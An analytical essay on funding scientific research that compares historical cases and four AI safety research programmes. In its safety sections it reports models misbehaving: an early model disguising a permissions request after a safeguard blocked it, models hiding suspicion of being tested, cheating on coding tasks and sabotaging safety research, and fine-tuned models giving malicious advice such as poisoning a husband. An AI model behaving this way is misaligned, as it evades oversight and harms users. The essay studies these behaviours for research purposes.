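Research on polywater began in the early 1960s, when Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet town of Kostroma, was studying water in very thin glass tubes and noticed a second liquid forming near it. Boris Deryagin, a leading Moscow expert on surfaces, took up the work. He reported that the liquid boiled far above 100°C, froze far below 0°C and was about 40% denser than ordinary water. Deryagin, who wanted to understand how surfaces alter liquids, concluded that he had found a new and more stable form of water.

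Western chemists began repeating the experiments after Deryagin described them in England in 1966. In 1969 an American team reported that the liquid absorbed light in a pattern unlike that of any substance they knew, and named it polywater. Researchers wrote several hundred papers, and one scientist warned that polywater might turn the oceans into more polywater. Then Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto at Bell Laboratories analysed some samples and found them full of ordinary impurities such as sodium. Rousseau wrung the sweat from his shirt after a game of handball and showed that it absorbed light in much the same way as polywater. In 1973 Deryagin accepted that impurities had caused the liquid's strange properties.

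Polywater shows that a funder cannot rely on independent confirmation alone, because laboratories that share a method can repeat the same error. Laboratories in several countries made the liquid and measured its odd properties, often correctly. But they all condensed tiny quantities in thin tubes of glass or quartz, where small amounts of dissolved material could greatly alter those properties. CRISPR researchers found their repeats in unrelated species, on different continents, while studying different questions, so contamination in Osaka could not explain the pattern in a microbe from a Spanish salt pond.

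CRISPR became easier to find as biologists sequenced more DNA, whereas chemists could make polywater only in tiny amounts, and even skilled ones failed to get it in many of their tubes. Irving Langmuir, the General Electric chemist, had warned about such cases in a 1953 talk on what he called pathological science, in which an effect stays near the limit of detection however hard people work on it. Ishino also claimed only what he had seen, while Deryagin went from the true observation that an odd liquid formed in these tubes to the claim that water has another form, which nobody should have believed without a chemical analysis of the liquid. A funder in 1969 could have asked for that analysis before paying for anything else.

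None of these checks shows that a real phenomenon will be useful. In the early 1980s biologists found another family of repeats in *E. coli*, just as real and puzzling, but that discovery has led to nothing comparable to gene editing.

Phenomena also differ in how quickly people find a use for them. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) describes doctors who tested a tuberculosis drug in the early 1950s and found that it failed but made some patients "inappropriately happy". The drug became the first antidepressant on the market. Another of the Council's examples is the green glow of a jellyfish, which Osamu Shimomura began to investigate around 1962 to find out how it worked. In the 1980s Douglas Prasher won a grant to copy the gene for the glowing protein, but his money ran out before he could use it to label other proteins, and he gave the gene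 to other scientists. One of them, Martin Chalfie, had learned of the protein at a seminar and used it to make parts of living worms light up. Biologists now use it widely. The glow was easy to confirm from the start, but finding its uses depended on people with quite different questions hearing about it.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

In May 1899 Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, asked the Smithsonian Institution for everything it had on flight. He wrote that he hoped to help "the future worker who will attain final success". He and his brother Orville flew gliders at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1900 and 1901. The 1901 glider greatly disappointed them because it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

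They had used a standard formula:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

Here *k* is a constant for the pressure of moving air, and *C* depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The accepted value of *k*, 0.005, dated from the eighteenth century. The Wrights worked out from their glider's performance that it should be about 0.0033, which alone would cut the predicted lift to two-thirds. For the lift to be only one-third of the prediction, *C* must also have been about half what they had assumed. They had taken their value of *C* from the tables of the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, whose wings had a different shape.

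That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a fan and a wooden box about six feet long, and in about two months they tested up to 200 small model wings. They got each result within minutes and, more importantly, could rely on it. Their balance compared the lift on each wing with the force on flat plates in the same stream of air, so if the fan ran a little fast, it affected both and the error largely cancelled out. They could also retest a wing if its reading looked odd.

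The Wright brothers then tested their wind tunnel results by building a glider from them. It flew between 700 and 1,000 times in the autumn of 1902 and performed much as they had calculated. On 17 December 1903 they flew with an engine, first for 12 seconds and later that day for 59.

Without the gliders, the wind tunnel results might have misled the Wrights. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, also tested small machines, and a quarter-size model of his aeroplane flew in August 1903. He launched the full-size version with a pilot twice that autumn, and it fell into the Potomac both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. His success on the proxy task did not show whether a much larger machine would survive its launch.

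### Candidate genes

Geneticists in the 1990s also had a fast test. They wanted to find the inherited causes of common illnesses and eventually better treatments. They picked a gene whose known function suggested a role in a disease, such as one that affects a chemical messenger in the brain, and compared how often people with and without the disease carried a particular version of it. A laboratory that already had blood samples could test a new gene in weeks.

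The early results looked excellent. In 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and his colleagues studied about 500 people and reported that those with a short version of a gene that helps transport serotonin were slightly more anxious. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and his colleagues followed 847 New Zealanders and found that people with the short version were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Many other groups built on these findings.

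Few such results held up. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed more than 600 reported links between genes and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times and had consistently replicated only six. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes most often studied for depression, in samples of about 62,000 to more than 440,000 people. As a group, those genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.

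This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose researchers test 1,000 gene variants and only five affect the disease. The effects are so small that a typical study has a 20% chance of detecting each one, and the usual 5% chance of a false alarm for each variant that has no effect. The researchers will find about one of the five real effects and get about 50 false alarms, so only about 2% of their discoveries will be true. In practice the share could be even lower, because a researcher who found nothing could try again with another version of the gene, another measure of mood, or only the women.

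The field recovered by accepting slower feedback. Around 2005, geneticists began scanning the whole genome, demanding far stronger evidence for each link and repeating their findings in new samples. A 2013 study of about 9,000 patients with depression found no such links, but a 2018 study of about 135,000 found 44 regions of the genome linked to the illness.

### Fast is not the same as trustworthy

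The Wrights and the candidate-gene researchers both got quick results, but a quick result is feedback only if it would have been different had the idea been wrong. A poor wing nearly always scored badly in the wind tunnel, whereas a gene with no effect on depression still appeared linked to it in one test out of 20, so thousands of tests produced many false positives.

Whether a fast trial worked depended largely on the size of the effect. The best of the Wrights' wings were so much better than the worst that rough measurements could tell them apart. The quick genetic test also worked when a gene had a large effect. In 1993 researchers found that one version of the APOE gene greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and other groups soon confirmed it. Before researchers run a test, a reviewer could therefore ask how large an effect they expect and whether the test could detect it.

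The Wrights also faced the consequences of their errors. If their wind tunnel results had been misleading, their next glider would have flown badly within a year, possibly with one of them aboard. A geneticist who reported a false link gained a publication, and many years could pass before anyone ran a study large enough to expose the mistake. As early as 1999, *Nature Genetics* asked for large samples and independent replication, but small studies of candidate genes continued for more than a decade.

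The DeepMind team's sparse autoencoders failed in a third way. Their technical scores were quick and repeatable, like the wind tunnel's measurements, but for a long time the team had no practical test, like the glider, to check them against.

### The six cases together

| Case | Stated aim | What people saw early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End-state plan:** Apollo, 1961 | Land a man on the Moon by 1970 | Smaller rockets already flew; planners listed the main unknowns | Landing in 1969 |
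| **End-state plan:** War on Cancer, 1971 | Conquer cancer, as campaigners hoped, by 1976 | Drugs worked on a few rare cancers; no general theory | Death rate rose until 1991, then fell by a third |
| **Striking phenomenon:** CRISPR, 1987 | Study one gene; later, explain the repeats | The same pattern in unrelated species | Gene editing in 2012 |
| **Striking phenomenon:** polywater, early 1960s | Explain a strange liquid | Many confirmations, all from thin tubes and tiny samples | Impurities; abandoned by 1973 |
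| **Fast feedback:** Wright brothers, 1899 | Help to achieve human flight | Repeatable measurements that predicted how gliders flew | Powered flight in 1903 |
| **Fast feedback:** candidate genes, 1990s | Find inherited causes of common diseases | Small effects in small samples | Most links failed to replicate |

These six cases can suggest when each sign can be trusted, but they can't be used to estimate how often it is right, because they are famous for how they ended.

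## Which AI safety research programmes have paid off so far

AI safety research is young, and its outcomes are less settled than those of polywater research or the Moon landing. But its founders wrote down what they were trying to do, so we can compare their hopes with what happened. Four programmes began differently enough to make the comparison useful: learning from human feedback, agent foundations, mechanistic interpretability and the study of emergent misalignment.

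### Learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano began writing about training AI systems on human judgements in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people judge how much they would like the results of its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people often cannot tell what an action will lead to and a system could behave well until it was able to do serious harm. Most researchers he spoke to rejected the idea simply because they thought human judgements would cost too much.

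A 2017 experiment answered that objection. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without ever showing them the score. The method repeats three steps:

1. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
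2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, then

chance that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

When two options have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose the first. That chance rises to 73% if the first option's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Chess ratings convert the gap between two players into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

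People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, taking three to five seconds for each comparison. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody knew how to write a formula that would reward one.

The researchers had unusually good feedback. They knew each game's score, which the agent did not, so they could check whether an agent that had learned only from human choices also scored well. Their theory of impact was that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards dealing with misalignment. Christiano had also sketched an end-state plan, in which AI assistants would help people judge actions too complicated to judge alone. There was no striking phenomenon, as other researchers had trained agents on human ratings and comparisons for years, and Christiano's group described its contribution as making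 the approach work on much harder tasks.

The main weakness of learning rewards from human preferences is reward hacking, in which an agent earns predicted reward without doing what people wanted. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported it early on, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their method, which added human demonstrations to the comparisons, still beat plain imitation in seven of nine games.

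Christiano planned to have a version for language models by the middle of 2018, but OpenAI didn't finish its first one until 2019. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed. The method is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published with those models in June, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful change in the section on training. A 2025 review of the field by Arb Research put the number of people working on this general kind of training at more than 500.

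### Weeks of acceleration

Christiano defended RLHF research in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can hardly study the harder failures until the basic method exists, that later proposals such as having AI systems debate each other reuse its parts, and that putting a theory into practice teaches a lot. He did not claim that RLHF makes powerful systems safe. These are mostly benefits to other research, so their value depends on how that research turns out. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but later thought he had been too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred. He said the best argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked on small models.

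In the comments on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT alone had brought roughly $10 billion into AI, and that at least half of that effect was due to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano then guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. On Habryka's numbers, RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks.

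These are guesses, and they may miss the main effect. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, and the effect of that is hard to express in weeks. He also pointed to Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies and had apparently not gone through RLHF. If so, ordinary training on good dialogue was a poor substitute for RLHF. But Sydney also differed from ChatGPT because it could search the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find.

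Christiano thought a more serious charge was that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models at all. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the push from GPT-1 to much larger models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this inside the company. Geoffrey Irving, who supported it, recalled that his colleagues struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Anyone who relies on fast feedback could end up pushing for stronger models in the same way, because if a safety method gives no clear results on weak models, its inventors have a reason to want strong ones sooner.

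### Agent foundations

Ngo is more hopeful about agent foundations, which has had almost the opposite history. MIRI made this mathematical work its main focus in about 2013. In 2015 Nate Soares, who led the organisation, described its approach as asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the problem were far simpler. The cannonball example in Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue follows the same reasoning. Although MIRI had no description of the finished system, Ngo believes it also hoped to build a safe AGI from its own theory, because it doubted that anyone could align the ordinary kind.

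Its best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, but a real reasoner may have to bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7 before it has time to work it out. Garrabrant's team treated a reasoner's confidence in a mathematical claim as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. They called a reasoner good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that such a reasoner exists and has many other desirable properties, such as learning to trust its own later beliefs, but their algorithm is far too slow to use.

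MIRI's research did not clearly show any of the three signs at the start. It worked from theoretical puzzles, which resemble a striking phenomenon but were not based on observation. Mathematicians could check its proofs quickly, but no experiment could show whether a theorem would help make a real system safe.

In 2017 MIRI began a separate, mostly secret line of research that involved more engineering. At the end of 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the organisation's focus. In January 2024 MIRI said that it now considered alignment research in general very unlikely to succeed in time, and would put policy and public communication first. The agent-foundations team left later that year.

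MIRI said it made the last change because it lacked time. It did not say that the mathematics was wrong or irrelevant, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 could accept MIRI's reason and still fund the work. Ngo expects AGI sooner than that, but in August 2026 he was still excited about agent foundations, which he now saw as a way to align neural networks that other people build.

It is hard to find anyone using MIRI's results. The closest thing to a use in Anthropic's June 2026 card is a test of how Claude reasons about decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects. But philosophers and economists worked on decision theory long before MIRI did, so the test is at most weak evidence of MIRI's influence.

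### Mechanistic interpretability

Chris Olah was among the first people to try to understand a neural network piece by piece, starting with networks that recognise images. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei dates this period to 2014–2020 and describes how some single neurons responded to recognisable things such as wheels or cars. One car detector worked by detecting wheels below the body of the car. This was striking because most people had assumed that networks were black boxes. Anyone with the same network could find the same neurons again.

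Olah also had a theory of impact. By 2019 he was telling other safety researchers that people might one day inspect a model for hidden problems before releasing it, and might design models more carefully once they understood them. He could quickly test whether an explanation was right, for instance by checking how a neuron responded to new pictures, but not whether it was useful.

Interpretability work moved to language models in 2021, when Olah, Amodei and others founded Anthropic. Few neurons in these models had a single clear meaning, so Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders and used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In April 2025, about eleven years after the work began, he conceded that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". His best evidence that the work was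 useful came from an exercise in which teams searched for a flaw planted in a model, and some of the teams that found it used interpretability tools.

Practical uses came within months, beginning with the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic tried several methods for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which map how features influence one another on the way to an answer), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state).

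The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* of April 2026 describes a more revealing case. An early version of the model tried to start a program with extra permissions, and a safeguard blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Its written reasoning didn't make clear whether it knew this was deceptive. Anthropic's researchers concluded that it did, after looking inside the model and finding that features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active at that moment. Such actions were very rare.

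Segerie had objected that a feature for guns might mean only that a model recognises guns. His objection matters little here, because the researchers wanted to establish recognition. They could already see the behaviour but did not know whether the model understood it as deceptive.

In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often suspects it is being tested or graded but does not always say so. Because reading the model's answers is not enough to detect this suspicion, Anthropic also monitors the model's internal activity for signs of it. Anthropic's November card still had a section on the model's internals.

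All these cards come from one company, whose founders include Olah, so they are not evidence that the whole industry relies on interpretability. The tools also work best when people already have a suspicion to check. In mid-2026, the safety researcher Owain Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a network is aligned by looking only at its internals. Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which looks very ambitious on Evans's account.

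### An accident with insecure code

Emergent misalignment is the newest of the four programmes and the only one discovered by accident. Truthful AI, the Berkeley nonprofit that Evans leads, found it while studying how accurately language models can describe themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the discovery.

The researchers had already trained a model on examples of people choosing risky gambles, and it then described itself as "risk-seeking", a word that appeared nowhere in the examples. Next they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that nobody pointed out. They asked the new model to rate the security of its code out of 100, then how well aligned it was, and it gave itself 15 for security and 40 for alignment.

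Jan Betley, one of the researchers, mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The model had passed a quick test, and the researchers could reasonably have stopped there, but they went on to try harmless questions. When they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans. When one of them wrote that she had had enough of her husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

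The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The team then changed the training data to find out what mattered. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The cause seems to be training on examples in which the assistant gives flawed code to a user who trusts it.

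Evans knows of no theory that predicted this result. In a small survey, his team described the experiment without revealing the outcome, and respondents did not expect the result.

He now thinks part of the explanation may lie in the character that the model plays. Suppose the model has to guess what kind of assistant would write flawed code without saying so. A villain would, and so would an odd specialist who sabotages Python programs and is otherwise kind and honest. If both would write the code equally reliably, then by Bayes's rule

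odds of villain over specialist after training = odds of villain over specialist before training

The training examples don't distinguish between the two, so the model relies on what it learned from human writing, which contains many villains and hardly any saboteurs of that kind. Evans considers this explanation incomplete, because networks can learn narrow habits.

### What other researchers did with it

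Within about four months, researchers at Imperial College London had followed up the result by training models on bad medical advice and similar data. These models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. OpenAI published its own investigation the same month.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, pushed the model along each of them, and found ten that strongly controlled its misbehaviour. The feature they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Pushing an ordinary GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and pushing a misaligned model away from it suppressed them.

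The researchers also found that 200 good examples were enough to reverse the damage done by training on insecure code, at least on their test questions. The toxic-persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before those questions did, so they proposed monitoring it during training. They had tested this mainly on models they had deliberately made misaligned, where detection is easier than when the problem is unknown.

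*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. By adjusting single features, the researchers made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This finding fits Evans's explanation well.

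Anthropic's researchers tested whether the effect could arise in normal training. According to 80,000 Hours, they let a Claude model practise on coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in other ways, and it tried to sabotage safety research when they set it to work on a real codebase for that research. Anthropic later found some unintended misalignment in models it was using internally, which had been trained to answer every request so that Anthropic could measure their most dangerous abilities.

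One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers state in the training prompt that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that context, so the model can learn it without taking on a bad character. In November 2025, nine months after the discovery, Anthropic announced that it was already using the method to train Claude.

The remedies may be weaker than they look. Evans's group reported in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that several of them, including inoculation prompting and further training on good data, can leave a model that seems fine until a prompt resembles the original bad examples. In one case, the researchers trained a model on a large set of normal recipes mixed with a few poisonous fish recipes. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the same question specified the maritime industry. Ordinary safety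 tests would probably miss this behaviour.

*Nature* published the original study in 2026. Nature Asia noted in its summary that researchers still do not know how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

### Signs and outcomes

| | Human feedback | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Began** | 2017 | about 2013 | about 2014 | 2025 |
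| **Striking phenomenon** | No | No, only puzzles | Yes | Yes |
| **End-state plan** | A sketch | No | Later, for some | No |
| **Fast feedback** | Yes | On proofs only | On explanations, not on usefulness | Yes |
| **True knowledge** | Yes | Yes, theorems | Yes, far from complete | Yes, widely replicated |
| **Used** | Yes, in most leading models | Hardly | Yes, in audits since 2025 | Yes, within a year |
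| **Reduced risk** | Disputed | No evidence | Plausible, unmeasured | Too early to tell |

All four programmes produced true knowledge, so that row can't help us decide which sign to trust. The row on use does vary, and fast feedback is the sign that matches it best. The two programmes that could test their ideas against real models from the start had a use within a few years or less. Interpretability researchers could test their explanations but not whether those explanations were useful, and the first use came after about eleven years. Agent foundations researchers could test neither, and their work has had no use yet.

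The last row contains no clear success. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of incidents during tests of its models' hacking skills. So nobody can cite a falling risk as evidence that any of these programmes has paid off. The safety work may still have helped, since the models had also become more capable and the risk might have been higher without it.

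### How far to trust the table

The table's obvious weakness is that it covers only four programmes, which were chosen because people had heard of them. Arb Research tries to track work that failed, but admits that it mostly captures research that somebody could already write a paper about. MIRI's secret research of 2017 to 2020 is an extreme example of what such a survey would miss. So the link between fast feedback and usefulness could be an illusion. Suppose 20 other safety programmes also had fast feedback, led to nothing and were forgotten. Then two of the 22 programmes with fast feedback, or 9%, would have led to something useful, instead of two out of two.

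At least one well-known programme with an explicit end-state plan is also missing. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to align much more capable systems. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. It dissolved the team after ten months, and Arb Research found no named successor in 2025. Several leaders had left, so the dissolution is better evidence about the company than about the plan, though that distinction would not have helped a funder who had backed the plan.

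Credit is hard to assign too. Christiano argued that his colleague John Schulman would pretty obviously have developed RLHF, or something as good, if nobody else had. Habryka answered that Schulman himself cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him of the commercial effects. Whoever is right, Christiano's argument applies to benefits as well as harms. If RLHF was coming anyway, his team did little either to speed up AI or to make it safer. Habryka complained that some people had used the argument to discount only the harms.

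The columns are also connected. OpenAI explained emergent misalignment with sparse autoencoders, which came out of interpretability research. The insecure code that Betley's group used came from an earlier study of models with hidden triggers, led by Evan Hubinger. That study was prompted by an idea from a 2019 paper, which Hubinger wrote with Garrabrant, of MIRI, about AI systems that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. So emergent misalignment can be traced back to MIRI in two steps. Saying that MIRI caused the discovery would overstate the link, since Betley's group could have found flawed code elsewhere. But "hardly" in the table may be a little unfair to agent foundations.

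A method can also be useful without being safe. Developers can use a reward model to train in whatever behaviour they want. Wang and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained with a reward model to answer every query, including harmful ones. Interpretability could also bring more money into the race that worries Ngo, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply it commercially to gain a "unique advantage".

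These results are early, since only two of the programmes are more than ten years old and emergent misalignment is less than two years old. TRACES suggests that untargeted research can take decades to become useful. Anyone drawing up this table in early 2025 would have written "not yet" for interpretability's use and had to change it by the autumn.

### What each camp can fairly claim

Emergent misalignment is a good example for people who think uses cannot be foreseen. Nobody predicted it, the experts in the survey did not expect it, and it was in use within a year. But it differs from Ngo's picture of Newton and Darwin, because the researchers were already asking whether a model can tell that it is misaligned. Once they had seen the answers about antifreeze, anyone in the field could see why those answers mattered. The case is a better argument for letting researchers follow a surprise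 than for funding work whose importance stays invisible for decades. Agent foundations, the programme closest to such long-term theoretical work, has had the least use so far.

The other side can point out that the most widely used method had a clear theory of impact from the beginning, and that its inventors tested the step sceptics doubted. They were right about that step but wrong about how soon the next ones would follow. A reviewer who had checked every step in the theory might still have missed the method's effect on the AI race, because the theory did not include it. The table does not support the stronger demand for an end-state plan. Christiano's sketch came closest to such a plan, and the part people adopted was the part he considered a first step.

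The strongest pattern supports the DeepMind team and others who trust quick tests, though a few forgotten failures would weaken it. The tests also had limits. Christiano's agents learned to do a backflip, a result that came quickly and was true but left open whether RLHF would make the world safer. Betley's model refused to give a napalm recipe, a result that came just as quickly but would have been badly misleading if the researchers had not also asked the model what it thought about humans.

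## Deciding what to fund when time may be short

The camps disagree about chances, payoffs and deadlines, and a funder can put all of these into one sum:

expected value = *p* × *t* × *V* − *C* − *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *t* is the chance that a success comes in time to matter, *V* is the value of the success, *C* is the cost and *H* is the expected harm. Ngo's case for open-ended science depends on a very large *V*. People who expect AGI soon worry mostly about *t*, and Wei Dai worries about *H*.

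Two hypothetical projects each cost $4 million and do no harm. The modest one takes one year and has a 50% chance of producing a better way to catch models that cheat on tests, for which the funder would pay up to $10 million. The long shot takes eight years and has a 5% chance of producing a theory of how networks come to have goals, for which the funder would pay up to $200 million. If time did not matter, the expected benefit would be $5 million for the modest project and $10 million for the long shot.

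But there is a deadline, after which no result can affect how people build the first dangerous AI systems. Nobody knows when it will come. Suppose the funder sees an even chance that it comes within *D* years, and thinks the risk is the same every year. A result that takes *n* years then has this chance of being in time:

*t* = 0.5^(*n*/*D*)

After subtracting the cost, the projects compare like this:

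| Even chance that the deadline comes within | Modest project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.4 million | −$0.7 million |
| 7 years | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 15 years | $0.8 million | $2.9 million |

The long shot has twice the expected benefit without accounting for timing, but it takes seven years longer. It ranks higher only if those seven years cut its chance of being in time by less than half.

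The answer depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If the long shot's chance of success were 10%, the ranking would flip at three and a half years. If it were 2.5%, the long shot would never rank first, however distant the deadline. Reviewers who can barely rank the better proposals cannot tell a 2.5% chance from a 10% chance, so the calculation is more useful for identifying which guess matters most than for choosing a winner. If the long shot also carried an expected harm of $1 million, perhaps because the theory might help people build more capable systems, the ranking would flip only at nearly ten years.

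### Buying information with a trial

A funder can commit the $4 million in stages. Suppose the first three months of the long shot are a trial that costs $200,000, and the funder pays the other $3.8 million only if the trial goes well. Suppose also that 80% of the ideas that would eventually succeed pass the trial, as do 20% of those that would not.

If there is an even chance of a deadline within seven years, a success is worth about $90 million after adjusting for the chance that it comes too late. Funding the long shot outright is then worth $0.5 million, and running the trial first raises that to $2.5 million. The trial rejects a fifth of the good ideas, which costs $0.9 million on average, but 77% of the time the funder avoids spending the remaining $3.8 million, which saves $2.9 million on average. The same trial would raise the value of the modest project only to about $1.5 million,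 because fewer modest projects fail and there is less money to save.

Everything depends on how the trial treats good ideas that start slowly:

| Good ideas that pass the trial | Value of the long shot |
|---|---|
| No trial | $0.5 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $1.2 million |
| 20% | −$0.1 million |

In the last row, good ideas pass no more often than bad ones, so the trial is worthless, and a funder who follows its results loses the entire value of the long shot. With these numbers, the trial is worth having only if it passes at least a third of the good ideas. That threshold would be higher if the slowest ideas were also the most valuable. If a trial passed 80% of good ideas but the 20% that failed carried half of the total value, it would raise the long shot's value to only $1.2 million.

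A time limit such as the DeepMind team's two weeks can reject good ideas, and nobody has measured what share it rejects. A funder can lower that share by asking for something that an idea that develops slowly could still produce early. After three months, for example, a theorist may have no useful method but should be able to say which explanation the work has ruled out.

### Which idea to explore first

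A funder with several uncertain ideas also has to choose the order in which to fund them. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a set of closed boxes, where opening a box costs money and reveals a prize, and the searcher can keep only the best prize. Weitzman proved that the searcher should give each box a score, open the highest-scoring box first, and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the score of every unopened box.

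The score is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and opening the box as well. If a box costs *C* to open and holds a prize worth *V* with chance *p*, and otherwise nothing, then

score = *V* − *C*/*p*

Suppose two groups each offer to explore the same safety problem for three months for $400,000. One has a 50% chance of finding a method worth $1 million, and the other has a 10% chance of finding a method worth $5 million. Each exploration is worth $100,000 on average after its cost, but the safer one scores $200,000 and the riskier one scores $1 million, so the funder should start with the riskier one. That order is worth $190,000 on average, compared with $150,000 for the reverse, because the riskier exploration has only a 10% chance of making the other not worth funding, while the safer one has a 50% chance.

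The rule assumes that the funder needs only one of the methods. But a way of detecting hidden goals and a way of preventing them might both be useful, in which case a funder with enough money should pay for both. The rule also assumes that testing one method reveals nothing about the others. But a bad result for sparse autoencoders lowers the prospects of every project that relies on them. Weitzman's full version discounts rewards that arrive late, which would greatly lower the score of an eight-year programme. The simple version therefore suits short trials better than whole programmes.

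### The share of a field and the next researcher

People often confuse how much of a field should be exploratory with what the next researcher should do. Suppose the best mix for a field of 100 people is 20 explorers and 80 people on focused projects. The next researcher should take up focused work if 40 people are already exploring, but should explore if only 10 are. Two people can agree on the ideal mix and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how many people are already exploring.

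Nanda's team argues only about what one additional researcher should work on. It accepts that some people should do undirected work but expects too many to choose it. To refute the team, a critic would have to show that too few people are doing undirected work now, not just that such work has produced great discoveries.

Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026, makes roughly the opposite complaint. It believes that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Both complaints could be right, since one is about interpretability researchers and the other about company safety teams.

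Nobody knows the best way to divide research money among projects of different risk, stage and field. *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* (Mohsin, 2026) still lists this as an open question, even though the US government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research and development. Small donors can ignore the question and consider only what their money would add, but a foundation that supplies much of a field's money has to consider it, because its grants change how the total is divided.

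### When AI does the research

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that they wrote up the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other areas of mathematics are also becoming cheaper to explore. In October, *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) described how Resolution's AI agents had written a checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem that one mathematical theory of learning relies on. A researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan. The agents then took about a week to produce some 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

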